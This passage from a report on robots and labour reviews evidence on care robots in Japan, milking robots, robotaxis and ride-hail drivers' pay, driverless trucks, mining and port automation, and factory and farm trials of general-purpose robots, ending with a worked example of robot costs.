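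*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used the same survey and subsidies and estimated that robots reduced the wage share by 7.7 percentage points. If a home employs a quarter more people and its revenue hardly changes, a smaller wage share means that people work fewer hours or earn less per hour.

In the 2021 version, the researchers also found that the monthly pay of regular nurses fell by about 22%. They suspect that monitoring robots reduced the need for night rounds, and so the number of night shifts, or that more nurses moved to part-time hours. In a government survey they cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. A nurse who gives up night shifts may be happy to earn less, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the lighter work made up for the lower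 pay. Care workers' pay did not fall significantly, perhaps because it was already close to the legal minimum.

The 22% comes from the same method as the 28%, so it may be exaggerated too. A simple comparison showed no link between robots and nurses' monthly pay. The main results of the 2026 version no longer include pay.

More than 60% of the non-regular nurses and care workers in homes for permanent care did not want to become regular employees, and many women in Japan choose non-regular jobs because they also look after a household. But a home with more non-regular posts may offer less to someone who needs a full-time income. The estimate for regular care workers is too imprecise to rule out a large loss, since its margin of error runs from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of about a sixth.

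Retention is the most encouraging result. About a third of homes said they had trouble keeping staff, and the subsidy estimate is that robots lowered this share by 26 percentage points, although the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 50. Lee and colleagues also found fewer people quitting in their later survey, which supports an improvement in retention but leaves its size uncertain.

### A subsidy lottery and fewer care workers

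One Japanese prefecture allocated robot subsidies by lottery in 2021. Because chance alone decided the winners, the lottery allowed a better test than one based on prefectures' plans, which may reflect many other things about them. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* compares the 72 facilities that won with the 128 that did not, using official records from 2020 to 2023.

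In the first year, the number of care workers at the winners fell by 1.11 relative to the losers. The difference shrank over the next two years. The share of part-time staff also fell slightly more at the winners, the opposite of what one would expect from the regional study. Weekly hours may have risen a little, but this estimate is imprecise.

The evidence of job losses is also weak. The range for the first-year effect runs from 2.20 fewer workers to 0.01 fewer, which barely excludes zero. The study has no direct record of which facilities adopted robots, so it compares those that won the subsidy with those that didn't. Some winners may not have bought robots and some losers may have bought them anyway, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. The year after the draw also fell during the pandemic, although that affected both groups.

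Still, a lottery makes it unlikely that robots increased the number of care workers at these facilities by anywhere near 28%. A fall of 1.11 workers would be less than 3% of the 42 care workers at an average home in the 2017 survey, and Lee and colleagues found a similarly small gain when the number of monitoring robots doubled. The care robots of these years probably raised or lowered the number of workers only slightly. With so many vacancies, a home that needs one fewer worker may stop advertising a job.

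### What remains for people to do

Robots are far from changing care work permanently. Transfer robots help with lifting, but a worker still has to be there. Monitoring robots alert staff to a fall but do not pick the person up. In a government trial at 40 homes, monitoring robots let one worker give help that had previously required several, but did not reduce the time needed. Homes can also install or remove a bed sensor without rebuilding anything.

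Beginners can also still find work in care homes. In Lee and colleagues' study, employment and retention rose mainly among part-time, less experienced workers. In German factories, by contrast, experienced workers kept their jobs while young people found fewer openings. A factory with robots may need technicians instead of apprentices, but a care home with sensors still needs people to help residents wash and eat.

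Night rounds are the task most likely to disappear, since a sensor can monitor a sleeping resident all night. Robots also create some new work for staff, who have to deal with technical faults and help residents confused by the machines. In research reviewed by Eggleston and colleagues, nursing staff were fairly open to robots for heavy or indirect tasks, but more worried about handing over bathing, feeding and companionship. This reluctance could slow adoption even if robots become able to do these tasks.

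### Milking robots

On dairy farms, a service robot can take over a job's core task, milking. Dutch farmers began using commercial milking robots in 1992, and they are now common in northern Europe. In a conventional milking parlour, people bring the whole herd in, usually twice a day, clean each cow's udder and attach the milking cups. With a robot, each cow is attracted by feed and walks into a stall when she chooses. The robot identifies her from an electronic tag, finds her teats with a laser or camera, cleans them and attaches the cups. One robot can milk around 60 cows because their visits are spread over the day and night.

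Milking is much easier to automate than care work. It is one task, repeated several times a day on every cow, in a stall that keeps the animal roughly in place. The robot still needs some perception because cows differ in shape and move around, but far less than it would need to help a frail person out of bed.

When robots do the milking, the farmer no longer works fixed shifts but remains on call. Sensors record each cow's milk yield and check for signs of infection. The farmer reviews these records, fetches cows that have not come in, cleans the equipment and answers alarms, sometimes at night.

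The effect on employment can depend on who did the milking before, as an example with invented numbers shows. On a farm with 120 cows, two people each spend two and a half hours on each of two daily milkings, a total of ten working hours a day. With two milking robots, the remaining work of fetching cows, cleaning and checking data takes three hours. The farm saves seven hours a day, or about 21 hours per cow a year. That is 49 hours a week, more than one full-time job. If the farmer's family did the milking, they may sleep longer or keep more cows, and nobody becomes unemployed, but if the farm paid milkers, at least one of them may lose their job.

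The change on such a farm can be permanent by this report's definition. People no longer attach the milking cups, and the farmer has arranged the barn around the robots. The farm no longer offers relief milking, which is often a first paid job on a dairy farm. As in Amazon's robotic warehouses, the main obstacle to going back is the building. A farmer who has removed the old parlour would have to pay for a new one and then find people willing to start work before dawn.

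## Driverless taxis, trucks, mine vehicles and port cranes

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have to cope with whatever is on the street, whereas a milking robot works in a stall built for it. Robotaxi owners don't have to rebuild the city to use them, and could withdraw them overnight. Mines and ports fall in between because their operators can close off a pit or a quay, and some of them replaced drivers there long before the public could hail a robotaxi. The longest records of what happens to drivers therefore come from mines and ports, but far more people drive for a living on public roads.

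### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service. In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). Its fleet totalled about 4,000 in October, and it reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In China, around 50 cities take part in pilot programmes, according to a 2025 Economist report cited in *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (2026).

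Waymo's fleet of four thousand cars is small compared with London's roughly 120,000 taxi and private-hire drivers, but it is concentrated in a few places. The market-research firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis account for 15% of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, as Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*.

The firmest figures come from California, where Waymo must report its rides to the state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. That is 50% more than a year earlier, though only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April. The two big Californian fleets have roughly 2,100 cars, so each car gives about 24 rides a day. A human driver averaging two rides an hour would give 16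 in an eight-hour shift, so Waymo's rides equal about 3,200 full shifts a day. Drivers have lost fewer shifts than that, because some of these passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or their own car.

### What drivers in robotaxi cities earn

Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their earnings, has published the most detailed figures on pay. Its *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025) compares median earnings in July 2025 with those a year earlier.

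| July 2024 to July 2025 | Robotaxi service launched or expanded | Pay per hour | Pay per trip | Trips per hour | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | −3.8% | −2.4% | +0.9% | −9.0% |
| San Francisco | June 2024 | −6.9% | −3.1% | −5.1% | +7.8% |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 | −4.7% | +0.4% | −9.9% | −18.4% |
| Austin | March 2025 | −5.3% | −5.3% | +1.3% | −7.0% |
| United States | | +1.0% | +3.4% | −2.7% | +8.0% |

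Hourly pay fell in all four cities and rose slightly nationwide. US consumer prices rose by 2.7% over the same year, so after inflation, hourly pay fell nationwide too.

The launch dates weaken the comparison. Phoenix and San Francisco already had robotaxis in July 2024, so their figures can reflect only the growth of existing fleets. Only Los Angeles and Austin gained a robotaxi service between the two months compared. Los Angeles also had large protests in the summer of 2025, which Hubbard says depressed Waymo's ridership until September. The protests may well have kept people from booking human drivers too, in the same month that Gridwise used.

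A later report, summarised in a press release by Gridwise (2026), adds Atlanta and runs to the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell by 5.3% in the five robotaxi cities, compared with 2.6% nationwide. Hourly pay fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but not in the other two. According to Quartz, pay per trip rose a little in most of the five cities, but drivers typically waited longer between rides.

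Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* finds that the median fee Uber and Lyft kept from each trip in the five cities fell from $2.61 to $2.25 over the two years to mid-2026, while the nationwide median rose to $3.54. In San Francisco the fee nearly halved, from $3.10 to $1.64, although the median rider still paid $16.95. Drivers' quarterly pay there rose by 16%, but pay was also rising nationally. According to Gridwise, average pay per trip across the country rose by 7.6% in the second year alone.

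Los Angeles drivers did worse. The platforms' fee rate there fell by only 3.3%, and a Gridwise analysis from October 2026 found that drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, 2026). Robotaxis have about the same share of spending in both cities, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps how hard the platforms have to compete for drivers.

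### Why hourly pay can hide lost work

Hourly pay is a poor measure of displacement among ride-hail drivers because they can log off whenever they like. For example, drivers in a city might work 1,000 hours a day and complete 2,000 trips before robotaxis take 300 of those trips. If the drivers all stay online for the same hours, trips per hour fall from 2 to 1.7, and hourly pay falls by about 15%. If they instead cut their hours to 850, they still complete 2 trips an hour and their hourly pay is unchanged, even though they have lost 15% of their work. The Los Angeles finding of less work and less total pay fits the second case better, though some drivers may have cut their hours for other reasons.

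Medians can also miss the people who lose most. Anyone who gives up driving drops out of the figures, and if the worst-paid drivers leave first, median pay rises. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports that some experienced drivers in Austin said their earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year. A few interviews don't show how common such losses are, but losses that large could occur alongside a median fall of 5% if most drivers work part-time and a minority depend on the work.

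Gridwise cautions that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other differences between cities. The gap in hourly pay between Los Angeles and the country was 5.7 percentage points. If pay in similar Californian cities without robotaxis had fallen by 3% for local reasons, robotaxis would account for only 1.7 points of that gap.

A better study would follow individual drivers, including those who quit, across all the apps they use. It would compare cities that got robotaxis early with similar cities that got them later, and check that pay had moved in parallel beforehand. Comparing neighbourhoods inside and outside Waymo's service area could understate the effect, because drivers may crowd into the areas without robotaxis and lower pay there too.

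Waymo's freeway pauses could also help show whether robotaxis take trips from drivers. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. It restricted freeway use again in all its markets in November after a Californian ban, according to Robocab Radar's *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles* (2026). Neither decision had anything to do with drivers' pay. If drivers got more long trips during the pauses while their short trips stayed the same, the limits on robotaxis would be the likely reason.

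*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) used a natural experiment at Lyft to estimate how changes in driver activity affected passengers. When more drivers were active, more people opened the app and completed rides. Robotaxis might enlarge the market in the same way, so each robotaxi ride may not take one from a human driver.

### From 200 drivers to 48 or 86 frontline jobs

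In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built cost models of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service to estimate how many people a robotaxi service needs. They rode in or watched operating robotaxis, studied documents and interviewed 27 experts on operations and regulation. They then counted the frontline workers, the people who run the service from day to day, such as drivers, cleaners, field technicians and remote assistants.

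They conclude that shifting work from taxis to robotaxis cuts frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. The table applies this to a service with 200 drivers. The last two rows assume that jobs grow in proportion to rides.

| Service that had 200 drivers | 57% fewer jobs | 76% fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline jobs for the same rides | 86 | 48 |
| Frontline jobs if rides double | 172 | 96 |
| Growth in rides needed to keep 200 jobs | 2.3 times | 4.2 times |

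Even if rides doubled, the lost jobs would not return. Kaplan and colleagues find that robotaxis cost less to run than taxis, but that labour is still a significant part of the cost. The cost depends most on how far each car drives and how much of its time it spends carrying passengers. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their Californian miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second.

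The remaining jobs pay more overall, but drivers may not get the better-paid technical ones. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars (Landymore, 2026). Others are gig workers, paid by the task to close doors that passengers have left open or to tow stranded cars. A tow can pay up to $80, but finding the car may take as long as an hour (Fortune, 2026).

The model dates from 2024, when fleets were much smaller, and its result depends on how many cars each worker can look after. According to California's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 times a day. If each case took five minutes, the work would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts a day for a fleet of some 2,100 cars. Waymo needs more people than that because a car blocking a junction needs help immediately, but remote assistance alone is unlikely to employ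 many former drivers. Cleaning, charging and repairs have to happen where the cars are, and should account for more of the local jobs.

### Fleets with both robots and drivers

For now, most cities with robotaxis also have human-driven ride-hailing cars, and in Austin and Atlanta passengers book Waymo's robotaxis through Uber. Wei, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) modelled such mixed fleets in *Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* and found that a platform makes the most profit by using both kinds of car when robotaxi costs fall within a certain range.

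A robotaxi costs its owner money even when it stands still, so the platform has a reason to give it the good fares first. Castro, Gao and Martin simulated the introduction of robotaxis in New York, using 1.1 million midday trips from January 2020. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum*, drivers earned less as robotaxis arrived, and some quit faster than the platform could replace them. The platform then had to send more fares to human drivers to keep them, until it owned enough robotaxis to operate without drivers. With 13,000 human drivers, 93% of people who wanted a ride got one, compared with 84% when there were 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and by 13% in Stapleton, a neighbourhood on Staten Island. Part of this decline is due to the smaller fleet, and the simulation covers only two hours of the day.

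Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Executive Summary Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, a paper from the Eno Center for Transportation, an American think tank, expect human drivers to stay because demand has peaks. If a city needs at least 100 cars at any hour and 300 on a Friday night, a company can keep 100 robotaxis busy all week, but another 200 would sit idle most of the time. Paying people to drive their own cars when demand is high is cheaper. On this view, human drivers would still work at peak times but lose the steady daytime work, which provides most of the income of the minority who drive full-time. A city with thousands of Friday-night drivers could then have hardly any who make a living from driving.

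Noh, Tunca and Xu, in *Evolution of Ride Services*, also think that platforms with human drivers have an advantage, because a robotaxi company has to buy every car itself, while a platform that needs more cars can raise drivers' share of the fare. Tunca told WTOP that this advantage will last unless robotaxi fares fall to about half of what ride-hailing companies charge, which he thinks is unlikely within five to ten years. The falling fees in San Francisco look like such a response, though a platform can survive this way without its drivers earning a decent living.

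Forecasters disagree most about cost. S&P Global, a financial data company, projects that robotaxi rides will cost over 60% less than human-driven rides, which cost $3.25 a mile, according to Quartz. That would easily cross Tunca's threshold. Yet S&P also expects robotaxis to provide only about 10% of American ride-hail trips by 2030 and to draw level with human drivers around 2041. If Waymo has 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the 10% forecast will probably prove too low.

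### Immigrant drivers and the dispute over robotaxis

Taxi driving has long been a way into work for recent immigrants, since it needs little capital and no local degree. In New York, a 2018 study of app-based drivers by the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich found that about 90% were immigrants and only one in six had a four-year degree. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) makes the same point about London, where self-driving taxis arrived in September 2026. New York's drivers are not typical of the whole United States, but immigrants are most heavily represented in big cities, where robotaxis also start.

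Many drivers also have debts, and those who borrowed to buy a car have to keep up the payments when fares fall. As independent contractors, American ride-hail drivers generally have no employer to retrain them or give them notice, so they lack the protections that may have softened the effect of robots in German and Dutch factories.

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union wants the city to charge 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride and spend the money on training and grants for displaced drivers (Axios, *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026). Waymo has a little over 200 cars there. If each gives 24 rides a day, as in California, the fee would raise about $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year, enough for $5,000 grants to about 175 to 350 drivers. The union also wants to bar robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport, which would keep some of the best fares for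 human drivers. It admits it has no hard data on lost income and relies on complaints and screenshots that drivers share in a group chat (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026). Drivers have also protested in San Francisco and New York.

Uber depends on human drivers but also sells rides in the driverless cars that compete with them. Regulators have mostly let driverless taxi companies expand. In August 2026 California's utilities commission approved Waymo's plan to cover 18 counties, although the state's vehicle authority later restricted Waymo's use of freeways.

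### Lorries: the motorway and the rest of the job

Developers of driverless trucks started with motorways, where long-distance drivers spend most of their day, because traffic there flows one way and nobody crosses on foot. The American company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Its competitor Kodiak had already started hauling sand for oil wells on private roads in Texas.

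Besides motorway driving, truck drivers back into loading bays, secure and check the load, fix small faults, find the right gate and get a signature. In many plans, the robot drives only between two depots beside the motorway, and people do the rest. The amount of work this removes depends on how much of the job is motorway driving. For example, if a long-distance driver spent eight hours of a ten-hour day on the motorway and a local driver with a dozen deliveries spent one, the robot would do 80% of the first driver's work and 10% of the second's.

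Early forecasts mostly ignored this distinction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), the Obama White House estimated that driverless vehicles threatened 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs, more than half of them in heavy lorries. A year later the International Transport Forum, which is linked to the OECD, warned that demand for lorry drivers in the United States and Europe could fall by 50% to 70% by 2030. Researchers who looked at what drivers do gave much lower estimates. In 2018 the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that 294,000 American long-distance jobs were at risk. Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco put the figure at 300,000 to 400,000 in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020).

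So far, even the lower estimates have overstated actual job losses. The United States had about 1.7 million drivers of heavy lorries in 2016 and just over 2 million in 2024, according to official statistics. The technology took longer than its developers had promised, and the economy had more goods to move. Growth in driver numbers doesn't refute the estimates by Viscelli or by Gittleman and Monaco, because they were of how many jobs the technology could take over once it worked, and driverless lorries had barely come into use by 2024.

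When job losses come, they may be hard to see. Annual turnover at large American long-distance carriers has often been around 90%, so a carrier could shrink its workforce within months by no longer hiring, as Amazon plans to do in its warehouses. Many new drivers also get their first job at these carriers, because local employers prefer people with experience. If robots take over motorway driving, local driving jobs will remain, but new drivers will lose the usual way to gain experience for them.

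The Teamsters, a union that represents many American drivers, backed a Californian bill that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless lorry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a similar bill in 2024. The requirement would have saved the drivers' pay, but perhaps only by protecting jobs without prospects, which Petrova and colleagues warn against.

### Haul trucks and control rooms far from the mine

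In 2008 the mining company Rio Tinto began using driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara, an iron ore region in Western Australia. By 2024 mines worldwide had about 2,000 such trucks. A haul truck carries ore or waste rock along the same few roads all day, and the mine can keep everyone else off those roads or fit every other vehicle with equipment that reports its position. Staff in a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise Rio Tinto's trucks and trains.

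Rio Tinto reported that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost around 15% less. The gain in hours is plausible because a driverless truck doesn't stop for meals or shift changes. But the company didn't publish a comparison that separates the effect of autonomy from that of other factors, such as newer trucks or better roads. Even if autonomy accounts for all the savings, they are much smaller than those S&P projects for robotaxis. A haul truck costs millions of dollars and burns a lot of fuel, so the driver's wage is a smaller share of the total cost than a taxi driver's.

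The clearest figures on jobs come from Canada. In 2018 the oil company Suncor announced that it would introduce more than 150 driverless trucks at its oil sands mines over six years. It expected to need about 500 fewer drivers and to create about 100 new positions, a net loss of 400 jobs. That is a reduction of 80%, slightly above the upper end of Kaplan and colleagues' range for taxis. These were plans, and Suncor intended to avoid many dismissals by retraining people and not replacing those who left.

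Mining employment in Western Australia grew in the years after the first driverless trucks arrived, because companies opened new mines and expanded old ones. The new jobs were often in different places and went to different people. A controller in Perth can go home every evening, which many people prefer to weeks in a mining camp, but towns near the mine lose the money that worker would have spent there. Sarah Holcombe and Deanna Kemp, researchers at the University of Queensland, warned in 2019 that Indigenous Australians were particularly exposed to job losses from automation. Mining companies had often promised them jobs in return for access to their land, and many of those jobs were entry-level, such as driving trucks.

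The change to haul-truck driving at these mines is close to permanent. People no longer drive the trucks, the company has redesigned the roads and traffic rules around the machines, and a beginner can't start as a driver there. A mine could still put people back in the cabs, since many driverless haul trucks are ordinary models with extra equipment.

### Container terminals and union contracts

Ports have the longest record with driverless vehicles, which a Rotterdam terminal began using to carry containers in 1993. Yet in 2021 the International Transport Forum counted only 53 automated terminals worldwide, with about 4% of total capacity, and found that they were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A 2018 McKinsey survey found that automation cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but also lowered productivity by 7% to 15%. An experienced crane driver can quickly deal with a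 damaged or misplaced container, which automated equipment handles badly. In most automated terminals, people still operate the cranes that unload ships, often remotely from an office.

This is close to so-so automation. Going back would still be expensive, because the terminal has replaced both its equipment and its layout.

Two 2022 studies of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach reached different conclusions about automation's effect on jobs. The Economic Roundtable, a research group working for the dockworkers' union, estimated that automation at two terminals eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, working for the employers' association, found that paid hours at the automated terminals had grown by 31.5% since automation, compared with 13.9% at the other terminals. Both findings can be right, because the Economic Roundtable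 estimated how many workers the same containers would have needed without the machines, while Nacht and Henry counted hours at terminals that were handling more containers. Some of that cargo may have come from neighbouring terminals, which would be the same business stealing found among French manufacturers. Both sponsors had a stake in the results, and two terminals are too few to support a firm conclusion.

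Dockworkers have more power over automation than almost any other group of manual workers, because a port strike quickly affects a whole economy. Ride-hail drivers, who work alone and can be replaced by anyone with a car, have no comparable way to bargain. On the American west coast, the dockworkers' union agreed in 1960 to let employers bring in machines in return for guaranteed pay and better pensions, and a 2008 contract explicitly allowed automated terminals. The east coast union has resisted automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it won a six-year contract that raises wages by about 62%, bans fully automated equipment and ties new semi-automated equipment to guaranteed jobs. When the contract expires in 2030, employers will be able to ask again for full automation.

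## Trials of humanoids and other general-purpose robots

Developers of general-purpose robots want a machine that can switch between tasks, unlike a milking robot or a driverless haul truck, which does only one job. Some are humanoids, and others are a pair of arms beside a workbench. They could take on work that older robots barely touched because the surroundings keep changing, such as building, cleaning, cooking, crop picking and repair. In 2025 and 2026, companies and universities tested such robots in factories, orchards and homes. One of the most reliable robots worked at a single factory station, soldering cables. Makers of humanoids have published little about how often people have to help their machines.

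### Learning from demonstrations and simulation

To teach a robot by demonstration, a person steers it through the task by remote control while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. Engineers then train a model to predict the next movement from the images. For *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm*, Rai, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded about 130 demonstrations of an arm reaching through leaves for the thin stem of a strawberry. A trained arm can steer towards the stem in its camera images, unlike a programmed one. After training, their arm could reach for the plant on its own but did not reliably detach the fruit.

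A robot trained on demonstrations can make a small mistake, end up in a position that none of them covered, and then make a bigger mistake. Engineers therefore let it attempt the task and have a person take over when it goes wrong, which gives them new training data. The robot can also learn from its own successes and failures. In tests by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described in *π\*0.6* (2025), practice and corrections more than doubled the number of espressos a robot made per hour and produced a similar gain in folding varied laundry.

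Robots can practise in simulation without breaking anything, which has worked well for walking and balance but less well for handling objects that are hard to simulate. The robot in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) harvested 92.3% of peppers in simulation. On an indoor test bed with real peppers on artificial plants, it harvested 30 of 47 (64%). In most of the failures, the cutter missed the stem by a small vertical distance.

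To teach a robot a new task, engineers often start with a vision-language-action model, already trained on images, text and recordings of many robots, and train it further on demonstrations of the task. In 2026 they also began using general AI models to plan a robot's work and choose among its trained skills. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), such systems matched or beat specially trained ones on many robot benchmarks within weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra. If these results carry over to workplaces, an employer could give a robot a new task by describing it. Small, varied jobs that never justified an engineer's time might then be worth automating.

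### What a demonstration, a trial and a paid deployment show

A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least once, in conditions its maker chose. Google, for example, reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model controlled a real four-legged Spot robot after practising in a simulation the model had built. This doesn't show how often the technology would fail during a working week.

A trial can measure speed and failures in a real workplace, although engineers may be standing by to help. A short trial can miss failures, since a robot that succeeds in 95% of one-minute tasks would fail about three times an hour. *Habilis-β* (2026) recommends running a robot continuously, typically for an hour, and counting every time a person has to restart it.

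Customers who pay for robots presumably expect some benefit, though they may be paying mainly to learn about the technology. Skild AI, which develops software for robots, reports more than 60 paying customers. Agility Robotics says its Digit humanoids have moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO. Neither figure shows whether the robots cost less than workers or how often a person had to intervene. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found that wherever companies disclose what happens when a robot can't handle a situation, a person takes over.

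### Three factory trials

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trial at a motor plant in South Korea owned by the researchers' employer, Neuromeka. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Siemens, 2026) describes a trial at a Siemens factory in Germany, and Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes one at a BMW plant in South Carolina. In all three trials, the company that developed the system also measured the results.

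| | Neuromeka | Siemens | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Inserting and soldering motor cables | Packing accessory bags into boxes | Loading sheet metal for welding |
| Robots | One two-armed station | One pair of arms | Two humanoids |
| Length of test | 5 hours 10 minutes | Two final trials, 30 bags each | Over 1,250 hours in 11 months |
| Speed | 159 seconds per motor; workers take 141 | Limit of one minute per bag; no human figure | About 150 seconds per cycle; 84 required |
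| Success | 322 of 324 operations | At most 57% | Not published |

The Neuromeka result is the strongest. The 159-second figure excludes time when the robot slowed or stopped for safety because someone came near. Over the whole period, including those pauses, the robot made 108 motors, or one every 172 seconds, which is still about 82% of the workers' speed. Workers take a ten-minute break every hour, so over a full shift the robot and a worker would produce about the same amount.

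The robot needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data per task, but the engineers spent over a year developing and installing the system. They made it reliable partly by making it less general, keeping ordinary programming for the predictable steps and using learned control only where parts varied. When they gave a general vision-language-action model the same small amount of data, it did worse.

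One operator used to run a coating machine, solder the cables and test the motors, which took 319 seconds per motor. Now the operator can do the other work while the robot solders, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the stage takes 160 to 176 seconds. Output at this stage could nearly double without another operator. But they expect output for the whole manufacturing process to rise by only about 5%, so the plant is more likely to need fewer operator hours at this stage than twice as many motors.

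Siemens trained a general model to do the whole packing task, using 2,535 demonstrations, or about ten hours of recordings. The team dropped two movements that people use, shaking the bag and curling it to fit, because the robot couldn't reproduce them well. The final success rates "did not meet expectations", and the study doesn't report them. It does give the percentage of failures of each type, and those percentages are possible only if the robot failed at least 13 times in each trial, which puts its success rate at 57% or less. In most failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, where they would keep the box from closing.

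At BMW, the humanoids lifted metal parts onto a fixture, and conventional robots then welded them. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots. They loaded over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, three per cycle. That works out to about 30,000 cycles of roughly 150 seconds each, although some of the time may have gone on testing or waiting for the line. Figure AI says it aimed for more than 99% accurate placement and no human interventions per shift, but it doesn't say whether the robots achieved either. In June 2026, BMW announced a test of the newer Figure 03 in sorting parts for the line, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*.

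### Apples, blueberries and strawberries

University and government researchers have published most of the crop-picking results, which makes them easier to trust than sellers' figures. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one two-armed robot in two commercial orchards in Washington State. The robot succeeded in 80% of 1,738 attempts, and each attempt took an arm 7.5 seconds. If both arms worked without interruption, they would pick an apple about every 4.7 seconds. In practice they would be slower, because a tractor has to pull the machine from tree to tree and an operator has to position it. The study doesn't compare the robot with human pickers.

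The robot uses learned perception to find the apples but calculates its arm movements by more conventional methods. An earlier version picked 82% of apples in a well-pruned orchard and 65% in a dense one, so growers could improve the robot's results by pruning differently.

Success can mean different things in these studies. *CLASP* (Xia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blueberry robot succeeded with 23 of 25 clusters in field trials. It counts a success when the robot grasps a cluster, even if the robot doesn't pick every ripe berry. The parts cost only $3,326, so the robot might be worth buying even if it is slow.

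*A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) cites a speed of 1.2 seconds per fruit for the fastest human pickers, who can keep it up for no more than four hours. A robot that takes six seconds per fruit but works 20 hours a day would pick the same number, 12,000. The prototype took 5.6 seconds in a successful indoor demonstration. But existing strawberry robots succeed only about 66% of the time, which would cut the daily total to about 7,900. The comparison also assumes that the person picks nothing after the first four hours.

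### Cleaning, cooking, building and repair

Figure AI tested its robots in 30 homes they had not seen before, and they completed 56% of whole tasks. The company used a strict standard, counting any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure, but 56% is still far too low for a cleaner who works alone. 1X sells a household humanoid called NEO, which company staff supervise remotely for chores it can't yet do. According to MIT Technology Review, NEO needs a remote operator for most tasks, so buyers are still paying partly for human labour.

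The evidence on cooking is mostly about single tasks. Physical Intelligence's robot had to make a double espresso within 200 seconds without dropping or spilling anything. In the laundry test, it had more than eight minutes to fold a button-up shirt. Kitchen and laundry workers do many such tasks in a shift, often several at once, and the tests do not compare the robot's speed with theirs.

Robots are further behind in building and repair. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reviews uses of robots from homes to laboratories, but has no section on building or repair. The closest use it covers is inspection, where Boston Dynamics reports that customers have more than 1,500 of its Spot robots. A conventional inspection robot walks a planned route and records data for people to interpret. Repair is much harder to learn from demonstrations, because a repairer may face a different fault every hour,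 and robots trained this way need new demonstrations for each new task.

### What an hour of robot work costs

This example uses invented numbers. A robot costs $30,000 a year and runs for 4,000 hours, so it costs $7.50 an hour. One supervisor, paid $30 an hour, looks after four robots, which adds another $7.50 per robot. An hour of robot work therefore costs $15. At half human speed, the robot needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so the cost is $30 per human-equivalent hour, the same as a worker who costs $30. In general:

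cost per human-equivalent hour = (robot cost per hour + supervisor's wage / robots supervised) / speed relative to a person

The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented robot | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| As described | $30.00 |
| Robot costs half as much | $22.50 |
| One supervisor for eight robots | $22.50 |
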